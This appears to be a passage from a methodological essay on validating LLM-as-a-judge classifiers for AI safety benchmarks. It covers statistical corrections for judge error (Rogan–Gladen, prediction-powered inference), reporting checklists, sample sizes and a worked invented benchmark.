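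The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels on 97% of these responses. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that high agreement gives little protection against wrong rates and rankings. If a judge agrees with people on a share $r$ of responses, its reported rate can still be wrong by as much as $1-r$ in either direction. With 97% agreement on each of two models, the judge is guaranteed to rank them correctly only if their true rates differ by more than six points. This is the worst case, but it can't be ruled out from the agreement figure alone.

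### Surrogate markers in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is quicker or cheaper to get than the outcome they care about. Baker and Kramer show in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) that a surrogate can correlate perfectly with the outcome within each treatment group and still lead researchers to conclude that the worse treatment is better.

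A judge can rank two models in the wrong order even if its scores correlate perfectly with human scores for each model. Suppose human harm scores equal the judge's scores for model A but are twice the judge's scores for model B, which gives a correlation of 1 for each. If the judge's average is 30 for A and 20 for B, B appears safer than A, but the human averages are 30 for A and 40 for B. A developer could cause this error by training model B to avoid alarming words without making its answers less useful to an attacker.

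Baker and Kramer describe a case in which a surrogate misled doctors. Hormone replacement therapy lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, so many researchers expected the therapy to protect women's hearts. A randomised trial of oestrogen and progestin found that the combination increased cardiac events. In another trial, men taking finasteride developed prostate cancer less often than men taking a placebo, but a larger share of them had high-grade tumours. Counting cancers could therefore mislead researchers about the drug's effect on deaths.

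A surrogate gives the right answer if it meets the Prentice criterion, which requires that patients with the same surrogate value have the same distribution of outcomes whichever treatment they received. For a judge, this means that the probability that a flagged response is unsafe does not depend on which model wrote it, and the same holds for unflagged responses. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a paper on cancer trials, notes that proposed surrogates are usually acceptable for individual patients but less often for treatment effects. Judge validations likewise tend to test individual responses, while benchmarks compare models. A judge has one advantage over a surrogate such as cholesterol, because it assesses the same response as the human does.

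### Working backwards from the judge's errors

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for imperfect screening tests in 1978. It solves the formula for the reported rate to find the true one:

$$\pi_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\hat\pi+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

For the judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, a reported rate of 14% corresponds to a true rate of $(0.14-0.10)/0.80 = 5\%$. With each model's own specificity, the formula also recovers the true rates of 10% for model A and 5% for model B.

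In practice, researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, first posted in 2025, give a confidence interval that includes it. If the judge labels $n$ benchmark responses, and the validation sample contains $m_1$ unsafe and $m_0$ safe responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

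$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{\hat\pi(1-\hat\pi)}{n}+(1-\pi)^2\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+\pi^2\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

with the corrected rate used for $\pi$. The first term comes from the benchmark and the other two from the validation sample.

Suppose the judge flags 14% of 1,000 responses, and in validation it correctly labeled 90 of 100 unsafe responses and 90 of 100 safe ones. The usual interval around the reported rate is about 12% to 16%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. Correcting for the judge's errors gives an estimate of 5%, plus or minus 7.5 points. Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval for small samples, which makes it 0% to 11.5%.

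Nearly 90% of this variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, because most of the benchmark's responses are safe. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot sample first and then choosing how to divide the remaining labels. Their rule would assign about 172 of the 200 labels to safe responses and 28 to unsafe ones, reducing the margin to 6.0 points.

The researcher could instead have people label 200 random benchmark responses and ignore the judge. At a true rate of 5%, the margin would then be only 3.0 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge is more precise than the same number of human labels on random responses. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the judge can label unlimited responses, the true rate has to lie in these ranges:

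| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which the corrected judge is more precise |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | None |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |
| 0.99 | 1% to 99% |

On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, none of the seven judges tested was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of general answer quality. According to the table, a judge must be highly accurate to be worth using on safety benchmarks where models rarely fail. The correction is more attractive when a researcher can reuse one validation sample for many models, but the judge's error rates must then be the same for all of them.

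### Multiplying by precision

A simpler correction multiplies the attack success rate by the judge's precision, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. This removes the false alarms but does not add the missed harms, so it gives

$$\hat\pi \times \text{precision} = Se\,\pi$$

When the true rate is 5%, the judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 has a precision of 32%. Multiplying the reported rate of 14% by this precision gives 4.5%, which is much closer to the true rate. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the result would be only 2.5%.

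To include the missed harms, people also need to label a random sample of the responses that the judge passed. If they call a share $p_1$ of the flagged responses and a share $p_0$ of the unflagged ones unsafe, the estimate is

$$\pi_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\pi\,p_1+(1-\hat\pi)\,p_0$$

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, $p_1$ was 0.99 and $p_0$ was 0.13. If those shares held on a benchmark where the judge flagged 10% of responses, multiplying that rate by precision would give 9.9%, but the full formula would give 21.6%.

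Multiplying the reported rate by the precision from a balanced validation sample would leave most of the error in place. For the judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, that precision is 90%, so the reported 14% would only fall to 12.6%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach has the judge label every response and people label a random subset. The researcher calculates the average difference between human and judge on the subset and adds it to the judge's overall average. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. A more general version gives the judge a weight, $\lambda$:

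$$\pi_{\text{corrected}} = \bar h+\lambda\,(\bar j_{\text{all}}-\bar j_{\text{subset}})$$

Here $\bar h$ is the human average on the subset, and $\bar j_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar j_{\text{subset}}$ are the judge's averages on the large set and the subset. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the simple version, and setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the judge's scores from the formula. The formula also works for graded scores.

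Suppose that a judge flags 14% of 10,000 responses, and that both people and the judge label another 200 chosen at random. People call 11 of the 200 unsafe, and the judge catches 10 of them but also flags 20 safe ones. On these 200 responses, the human rate is 5.5% and the judge's rate is 15%, so the average difference is −9.5 points:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 14.0% | ±0.7 points, around a biased figure |
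| Human labels alone | 5.5% | ±3.2 points |
| Simple correction ($\lambda = 1$) | 4.5% | ±4.3 points |
| Weighted correction ($\lambda = 0.32$) | 5.2% | ±2.7 points |

The simple correction is less precise than the human labels alone, because the judge's many false alarms make the differences between human and judge labels noisy. The best weight for the judge's labels is approximately the covariance of human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. With that weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from human labels alone, apart from the error in estimating the weight.

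Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends a similar design, in which the judge assists human raters instead of replacing them. Kim calculates the number of human ratings from the statistical power the study needs and assigns more of them to the kinds of response on which the judge predicts human ratings poorly.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues calculate the greatest saving that this approach allows. If the judge has labelled a very large number of responses, each human label is worth as much as

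$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

labels without the judge, where $r$ is Pearson's correlation between human and judge. They prove that no other unbiased method can do better with safe/unsafe labels on randomly chosen responses, unless it uses further information about the responses.

So correlation is the right statistic for this purpose. The human labels correct the bias, and a consistent bias costs nothing. The invented judge from earlier sections compresses the scale, but its correlation of 0.92 could reduce the number of human ratings more than sixfold. The correlation has to come from the responses the benchmark will use, however, because it depends on how common unsafe responses are. For the judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the saving is:

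| True rate | Value of each human label |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 1.3 |
| 1% | 1.1 |

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that a judge can save at most half of the human labels if its agreement with humans is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. In a safety benchmark, the score is the share of safe responses. For a model that is safe 95% of the time, the limit therefore applies to any judge that agrees with humans on 50% to 95% of responses. A judge that called every response safe would reach 95% agreement, so the limit applies to many judges with impressive agreement.

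A better judge raises the limit on the saving, to fourfold if its errors are half as common as the model's unsafe answers. Dorner and colleagues note that the saving can be larger when judging a task is much easier than performing it, which may be true of recognising a harmful answer. Dividing responses into groups before sampling can also help, though in their experiments it rarely raised the saving above twofold for leading models. On two benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, the saving exceeded twofold only when the strongest models judged a much weaker one.

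### When the corrections fail

Each correction assumes that something is the same in the validation sample and the benchmark:

| Correction | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Multiplying by precision | Precision, with no missed harms |
| Labelling flagged and unflagged samples | The share of unsafe responses in each |
| Simple prediction-powered inference | The average difference between human and judge |

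If only the share of unsafe responses differs between the validation sample and the benchmark, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works, but the other three generally do not. Lee and colleagues confirmed this for all but the precision method in a simulation where the true rate was 50% in the benchmark and between 25% and 75% in the validation sample. A researcher can avoid the problem by drawing the human-labelled responses at random from the benchmark itself, but this requires new labels for every model.

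The Rogan–Gladen correction fails when the judge's error rates differ between models. If a researcher corrected the rates for models A and B using the judge's average specificity on the two, 0.915, the estimates would be 6.1% and 9.1%. The order would still be wrong, and dividing by $J$ would widen the gap from 2.4 points to 2.9.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case among multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's:

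| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and the error was not apparent from its interval. Only prediction-powered inference ranked the models correctly, but it overstated the difference by ten points. On mathematics questions, the models were almost equally accurate and the judge's $J$ did not differ significantly between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. So a non-significant difference in $J$ is not enough to justify using the same error rates across models.

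When a judge is near chance, correcting its reported rate magnifies any error in that rate, even if the judge's error rates are stable. When $J$ is 0.1, a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. Weighted prediction-powered inference is safer here because the weight on the judge's labels falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels.

If the validation set has few unsafe responses, the judge's sensitivity is uncertain, and so is the corrected rate. If the judge catches 9 of 10 unsafe validation responses, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it also has a specificity of 99% and flags 4% of a benchmark, the corrected rate would be 3.2% with a sensitivity of 95%, but 5.1% with a sensitivity of 60%. The correction can also give a negative rate, which researchers would usually report as 0%. This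 would happen if a judge flagged 2 of 100 safe validation responses but only 1% of the benchmark. The judge's true false alarm rate could still be well under 1%, in which case some of the flagged benchmark responses would be actually unsafe.

### A correction tested on code feedback

*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a 2025 study from AICET at the National University of Singapore, tested a correction for judge error on a task unrelated to safety. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school pupils, then judged one another's feedback. The judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With these error rates, the judges would report about 6% invalid feedback for a model whose true rate was 10%, and about 8% for a model whose true rate was 20%.

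The researchers compared several ways of estimating how often each model's feedback was valid:

| Method | Largest error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Individual judges | 17.6 |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Invalid if at least 4 of 14 judges object | 2.8 |
| Regression using human labels | 1.2 |

The majority vote helped little because the judges shared the same bias towards approval. Requiring only four objections worked much better, but that threshold suits this group of judges and could produce many false alarms with stricter ones. The regression estimated each judge's error rates from human labels on feedback by five models, and those labels took about 200 person-hours to produce. People had labelled feedback from only six models, so each correction based on five could be tested only on the sixth. An error of 1.2 points is promising, but it gives little indication of how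 the method would perform on a model that makes different kinds of mistakes.

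## What a benchmark should report before a judge replaces human raters

No existing standard covers everything a reader needs to know before relying on a judge's figures instead of human ratings. Medical researchers have detailed checklists for comparing two measurement methods. Newer guidance on AI evaluation includes instructions to validate judges, but little detail on how accurate a judge must be. Organisations that score essays by computer have gone further and set numerical limits, including on average error.

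### Medical checklists

Medical journals can use the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), a checklist of 15 items. Under two of these items, authors should describe their statistical analysis and report their estimates with a measure of uncertainty. Authors can do both and still choose a poor statistic, so other researchers have written more specific checklists for limits of agreement.

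Gerke (2020), in *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis*, compared seven lists of reporting standards and recommended the longest, which has 13 items. Under that list, researchers should set acceptable limits of agreement beforehand, describe how the data are structured and estimate the repeatability of each method. They should plot the differences, check them for skew and trends, and report the bias and both limits of agreement with confidence intervals. The remaining items cover the range of measurements, any transformation of the data, the software and the statistical assumptions.

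Gerke then applied the list to a study of the size of a heart chamber, in which a doctor and seven radiographers had measured the same scans. The limits of agreement were −2.39 and 2.36 cm², for an average area of 24.1 cm². One item on the list is to set acceptable limits in advance. Nobody had done this, so Gerke, a specialist in agreement statistics, had to decide afterwards whether the observed limits were close enough.

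One item on the list would help readers of judge validations recognise range restriction. The researcher shuffles one set of measurements so that each is paired with the wrong patient, then recalculates the standard deviation (SD) of the differences. In Gerke's data, the true pairs had an SD of 1.21 and 1,000 random shuffles never gave less than 7.12, so the patients varied enough for a useful test. For the invented judge from earlier sections, shuffling would raise the SD of the differences from 8.5 to about 25 if human scores have an SD of 20, but only from 6.2 to 8.6 if human scores have an SD of 5. In the narrower sample, the judge's score for the right response is only slightly closer to the human score than its score for a random one.

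### Guidance on AI evaluation

The nearest equivalent for language-model judges is the 11-item checklist of Rao and Callison-Burch. Researchers should first state what the judge produces, such as a yes/no verdict or a score from 1 to 5. For verdicts, they should publish the full table of counts, or at least precision and sensitivity. They should also report how often the judge gave no usable verdict, because a kappa of 0.7 means something different if the judge declined to assess 40% of responses than if it declined 5%. If every human label on a criterion is the same, researchers should publish the counts and mark the coefficient as unavailable instead of dropping the criterion.

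A benchmark should also report how it combines results across criteria. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's examples, a judge has a kappa of 0.9 on a common, easy criterion and 0.2 on a rare, hard one. Averaging the two kappas gives 0.55, but pooling all the verdicts gives a kappa above 0.8. In a safety benchmark, the rare criterion could be the one for the most serious harms.

The checklist does not require an acceptance limit or an estimate of how the judge's errors change the benchmark's result. It also assumes that the human labels are reliable, which Rao and Callison-Burch admit is doubtful for subjective tasks.

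Governments have also begun to publish guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which released *Best Practice* in July 2026. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It was formerly the network of AI safety institutes that tested judges across languages. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, check the grader for bias, use the same criteria and grader for every model, and keep the judge's logs with a record of model versions, prompts and settings. It also mentions prediction-powered inference as a way to make judge-based results more reliable.

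This is sound advice, but the document mainly concerns tests of what models can do. It excludes the main uses of safety judges, which are testing safeguards, such as whether models refuse harmful requests, and testing how models tend to behave. It also sets no sample size for validating a judge and no limit on the judge's error.

The network recommends that evaluators who refine a prompt use different data for the final results, and suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. A judge's prompt needs the same separation, because a judge will look too accurate on the responses that researchers used to improve it. But for a judge, most of the labels should normally go to validation. If people have labelled 300 responses, the suggested split would leave only 60 to 90 for validation, and the network notes that the absolute number of items usually matters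 more than the percentage.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a draft guide on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31. In early December 2026, NIST's list of updates still showed no final version. The newest evaluation guide listed was another draft, about measuring how much AI improves people's ability to carry out tasks.

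Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's reporting practices, under which evaluators should quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual items as well as averages, and qualify their claims. The draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers add evidence that grading errors can distort more than the main score. In a customer-service benchmark with some wrong answer keys, AI agents that solved a task and were confident could count as overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost all the agents predicted their own success more accurately.

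STREAM, a reporting standard proposed in 2025, covers what developers should disclose about tests of their models' chemical and biological capabilities, including how they graded the answers. It concerns dangerous capabilities, so a benchmark that measures refusals or jailbreaks would need to adapt it.

### Limits on average error in essay scoring

Testing organisations started using software to score essays long before language models could do it. In 2012, David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US testing organisation, published a framework for deciding when such software is good enough. It has four main numerical checks:

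| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| Weighted kappa and correlation between software and human | At least 0.70 |
| Loss of agreement compared with two humans | No more than 0.10 |
| Difference between average software and human scores | No more than 0.15 SD |
| The same difference within a subgroup of test takers | No more than 0.10 SD |

Correlation counts here, but a high correlation can't compensate for a large bias. The subgroup limit is stricter than the overall one because software that is fair on average can still consistently score one group of students too low.

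The invented judge would pass the overall checks. Its correlation is 0.92, its weighted kappa would be close to its concordance of 0.88, and its bias of −2 points is 0.10 SD. But it would fail the subgroup check. If responses about weapons had an average human score of 70 and the same SD of 20, the judge would score them 11 points too low on average, or 0.55 SD. A safety benchmark that borrowed only the 0.70 threshold would leave out the subgroup check, which is the most useful part of the framework.

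The limits are the same whatever a score is used for, which is a weakness. An average error of 0.15 SD could be trivial in homework feedback but could change many results near the pass mark of an exam.

Researchers who score essays with language models have not settled on one way to report agreement. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies. They took weighted kappas from 38, with values from 0.00 to 0.97. For another 22, they had to use Pearson's or Spearman's correlation, which they describe as measures of association. Some papers gave only their best result and others an average or a range, so the reviewers did not pool the results. Safety benchmarks will be equally hard to compare if each reports a different statistic.

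### A proposed minimum

The following table is a proposal, not an existing standard. It lists what a benchmark should publish for each use of the judge.

| What to publish | Ranking models | Estimating a rate | Deciding on single responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling plan and prevalence | Random flagged and unflagged responses from every model | Random flagged and unflagged responses from the benchmark | Random responses from the traffic that the judge will handle |
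| Acceptance limit and its reason | Largest error in the gap between two models | Largest error in the rate | Largest share of missed harms and of wrong flags, or largest error in one score |
| Full table of counts | For each model | For each published rate | For each type of harm |
| Size of the errors, with 95% intervals | Sensitivity and specificity, or bias, for each model | Sensitivity and specificity, or bias at each level of severity | Sensitivity, specificity and precision, or limits of agreement at each level of severity |
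| Named subgroups | The models, and writing styles that differ between them | Every language or topic with its own rate | Groups of users, and the most severe harms |
| Comparison with a held-out human | For each model | Over the whole benchmark | Separately for severe responses |
| Corrected headline result | Corrected gap with its interval | Corrected rate with its interval | None, but publish the share sent to people for review |
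| Judge version and prompt | Model version, full prompt, settings and cut-off | The same | The same |
| Date of revalidation | When a new model joins the ranking | When the models or the prompts change | At fixed intervals, and when the traffic changes |

The counts should include responses on which the judge gave no usable verdict. If the sample contains equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, the benchmark should also publish the share of all responses that the judge flags, because readers need it to calculate sensitivity.

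The acceptance limit has to come from the decision the benchmark informs. If a developer will release a model only if fewer than 5% of its answers are unsafe, and expects about 3%, an error of two points could change the decision. If a leaderboard counts models within three points of each other as tied, an error of up to three points in the difference between two models' scores is acceptable. Researchers should publish the limit before labelling starts.

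Correlation is still useful as a first check on the judge and for estimating how many human labels the judge can save. A benchmark can report it for these purposes, together with the standard deviation of the human scores, but it should not be the basis for accepting or rejecting the judge.

Any change to the judge's prompt or model version requires a new validation. A provider can also change how it runs a model under the same name, and the network warns that outputs can vary even at the least random setting. Benchmark designers can check whether verdicts have shifted by rerunning the judge on a fixed set of responses before each release. This needs no new human labels unless the verdicts change. A new model under test, however, may write in a style that the judge handles badly, and only new human labels can show whether it does.

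With this information, researchers can apply a simple decision rule:

1. Estimate the judge's error in the published result, with a 95% interval, for the whole benchmark and for each named subgroup.
2. If every interval lies within the acceptance limit, accept the judge's own figures.
3. If not, correct the result using human labels from the same benchmark. If the 95% margin of each corrected figure is within the limit, accept the judge with the correction and publish the corrected figures as the main result.
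4. Otherwise, keep human raters, at least for the subgroups that failed.

Step 3 doesn't help with single decisions, because it corrects an average and leaves each verdict unchanged. Developers can instead move the judge's cut-off and validate the judge again, or have people review its verdicts.

### How many responses to label

To estimate a sensitivity of about $p$ to within a margin $d$, a researcher needs roughly

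$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{d^2}$$

unsafe responses. For a sensitivity near 0.9 and a margin of 0.05, this is about 138. A margin of 0.10 requires only 35, and a margin of 0.02 requires 864. These are numbers of unsafe responses, so the total depends on prevalence. If one response in ten is unsafe, people must label about 1,380 random responses to find 138 unsafe ones. At the 3.1% that *MUSE* measured for direct harmful requests, they would have to label about 4,450.

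A perfect result on a small sample is weaker evidence than it looks. If a judge misses a share $q$ of unsafe responses, the probability of no misses in $n$ of them is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the data still allow:

$$q = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A judge that catches all 60 unsafe responses in a sample could therefore miss about 5% of unsafe responses in use. By the same formula, researchers would need about 3,000 safe responses without a false alarm to show that a judge's specificity is at least 99.9%, which matters when harm is rare.

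These numbers assume that each response is independent evidence, but responses to the same prompt often are not. With $m$ responses per prompt, and a correlation of $c$ between the judge's errors on responses to the same prompt, $n$ responses are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,c}$$

independent ones. With four unsafe responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the researcher needs about 260 unsafe responses instead of 138. Collecting more responses to the same prompts soon stops helping. If the correlation is 0.5, any number of responses to 50 prompts is worth less than 100 independent responses. It is usually better to label one response to each of many prompts.

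To calculate intervals for related responses, researchers can resample whole prompts, as for limits of agreement, or fit a regression model with a separate term for each prompt. In AI 800-3, NIST applies regression models of this type to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and finds that they often quantify uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

For graded scores, researchers can use the sample sizes given earlier for limits of agreement. Only one of the seven medical checklists in Gerke's review requires authors to justify their sample size.

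### An invented benchmark

Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model, A and B, by having each answer the same 4,000 harmful requests in English once. The judge flags 15% of A's answers and 8% of B's, so B looks about twice as safe.

Earlier versions of the model differed by more than 4 points. Errors of up to 2 points in each rate could not reverse such a gap, so the developer sets an acceptance limit of 2 points. Three people then label a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and their majority vote is the human reference.

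| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 200 flagged, 300 unflagged | 200 flagged, 300 unflagged |
| Acceptance limit for the rate | 2 points | 2 points |
| Flagged answers | 150 unsafe, 50 safe | 160 unsafe, 40 safe |
| Unflagged answers | 6 unsafe, 294 safe | 9 unsafe, 291 safe |
| Answers without a verdict | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 87% (75% to 94%) | 70% (55% to 82%) |
| Specificity | 96% (95% to 97%) | 98% (98% to 99%) |
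| Rate reported by the judge | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| Corrected rate, which is also the prevalence | 13.0% ± 1.8 | 9.2% ± 1.9 |
| Judge's error in points | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.7) | −1.2 (−3.0 to +0.7) |

The subgroups are the two versions, because the benchmark compares them. To compare the judge with a held-out human, the developer weights the sample to represent all 8,000 answers. The judge agrees with one rater on 92% of them, while two raters agree with each other on 94%. The developer publishes the judge's prompt and model version, and plans to validate the judge again for the next release.

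Under the decision rule, the developer can't publish the judge's own rates, because both intervals for its error extend beyond 2 points. The corrected rates have margins of 1.8 and 1.9 points, so the developer accepts the judge with the correction. Version B is still safer, but by 3.8 points (95% interval 1.1 to 6.4) rather than the 7 points in the judge's uncorrected rates. Agreement of 92% with a human rater would not have shown that the judge nearly doubled the gap.

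The sensitivity estimates are much less certain than the corrected rates. People found only six missed harms for version A and nine for version B, so the difference between 87% and 70% could be due to chance. A researcher who needs the sensitivity itself, for example to decide whether the judge can screen for severe harm, would have to label many more unflagged answers.

The judge's verdicts are still useful, because they made it possible to show that version B is safer without collecting more human labels. Without the judge, labelling 500 random answers from each version would have given a margin of error of about 3.9 points on the gap, and the interval would have included zero.

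Whether to let the judge block answers automatically is a separate decision. A quarter of the answers it flagged from version A were safe, as were a fifth of those from version B. If the developer allowed at most one wrong block in ten, people would have to review the flagged answers. The developer would also have to validate the judge on ordinary traffic, where unsafe answers are rarer and a larger share of the flags would probably be wrong.

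### Objections

Many research groups will object to the time and expense. In the example, three people each label 1,000 answers, which takes 50 hours in total at one minute per answer. Labelling all 8,000 answers this way would take 400 hours. Even 50 hours may be too much for a small team, and specialists in chemistry or psychiatry are expensive. The network acknowledges that evaluators with few resources have to set priorities, but does not say which practices should come first.

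A small team can start by publishing the counts from any human check it has already done, along with the judge's prompt and version. None of this requires collecting more data. If the team can afford only 100 labels, it should include a random sample of unflagged responses and publish the wide intervals that result. It can then limit its claims to what the evidence supports, for example by saying that an attack works often instead of giving a precise success rate.

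A second difficulty is that safety judges have no agreed acceptance limits, so researchers could choose limits generous enough that their judge is sure to pass. But publishing a limit with a reason lets readers disagree with it, which they can't do if researchers only call their kappa "substantial". Readers with a stricter limit can apply it to the published intervals. A benchmark designer who can't say how large an error would matter probably hasn't decided what the benchmark is for. Common limits may emerge for common uses, as they did for blood pressure monitors and essay scoring.

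When a benchmark is only used to rank models, the size of the judge's errors doesn't matter if the judge makes the same errors on every model, but that has to be checked. The agreement figures alone are enough to establish the order of two models if the reported gap between them is larger than the sum of the judge's disagreement rates on each. In the example, the judge disagrees with the reference on about 5.5% of version A's answers and 4.4% of version B's. The sum is 9.8 points before rounding, more than the reported gap of 7, so the developer needed the corrected rates to be sure of the order. If one model fails 5% of the time and another fails 60% of the time, a benchmark could rely on this check and skip the correction, with some allowance for uncertainty in the disagreement rates.

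In some cases human raters are no better than the judge, and some researchers will say there is then little point in using them as a reference. The comparison with a held-out human tests whether this is the case. If the judge does as well as the held-out human, including on severe responses and in each named subgroup, there is a good argument for using it in place of a single rater. The ETS framework uses a similar comparison when it limits the loss of agreement to 0.10, but it also requires agreement of at least 0.70, so unreliable raters don't lower the standard for the software.

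If the raters disagree because the criteria are unclear, replacing them with a judge will not solve the problem. The judge will apply one interpretation to thousands of responses, and the consistent results may hide that people never agreed on what the score should measure. Recording every label that a rater finds reasonable, as Guerdan and colleagues propose, would at least show how many responses are affected. The designers can then rewrite the criteria or publish the rate under both a strict and a lenient reading.
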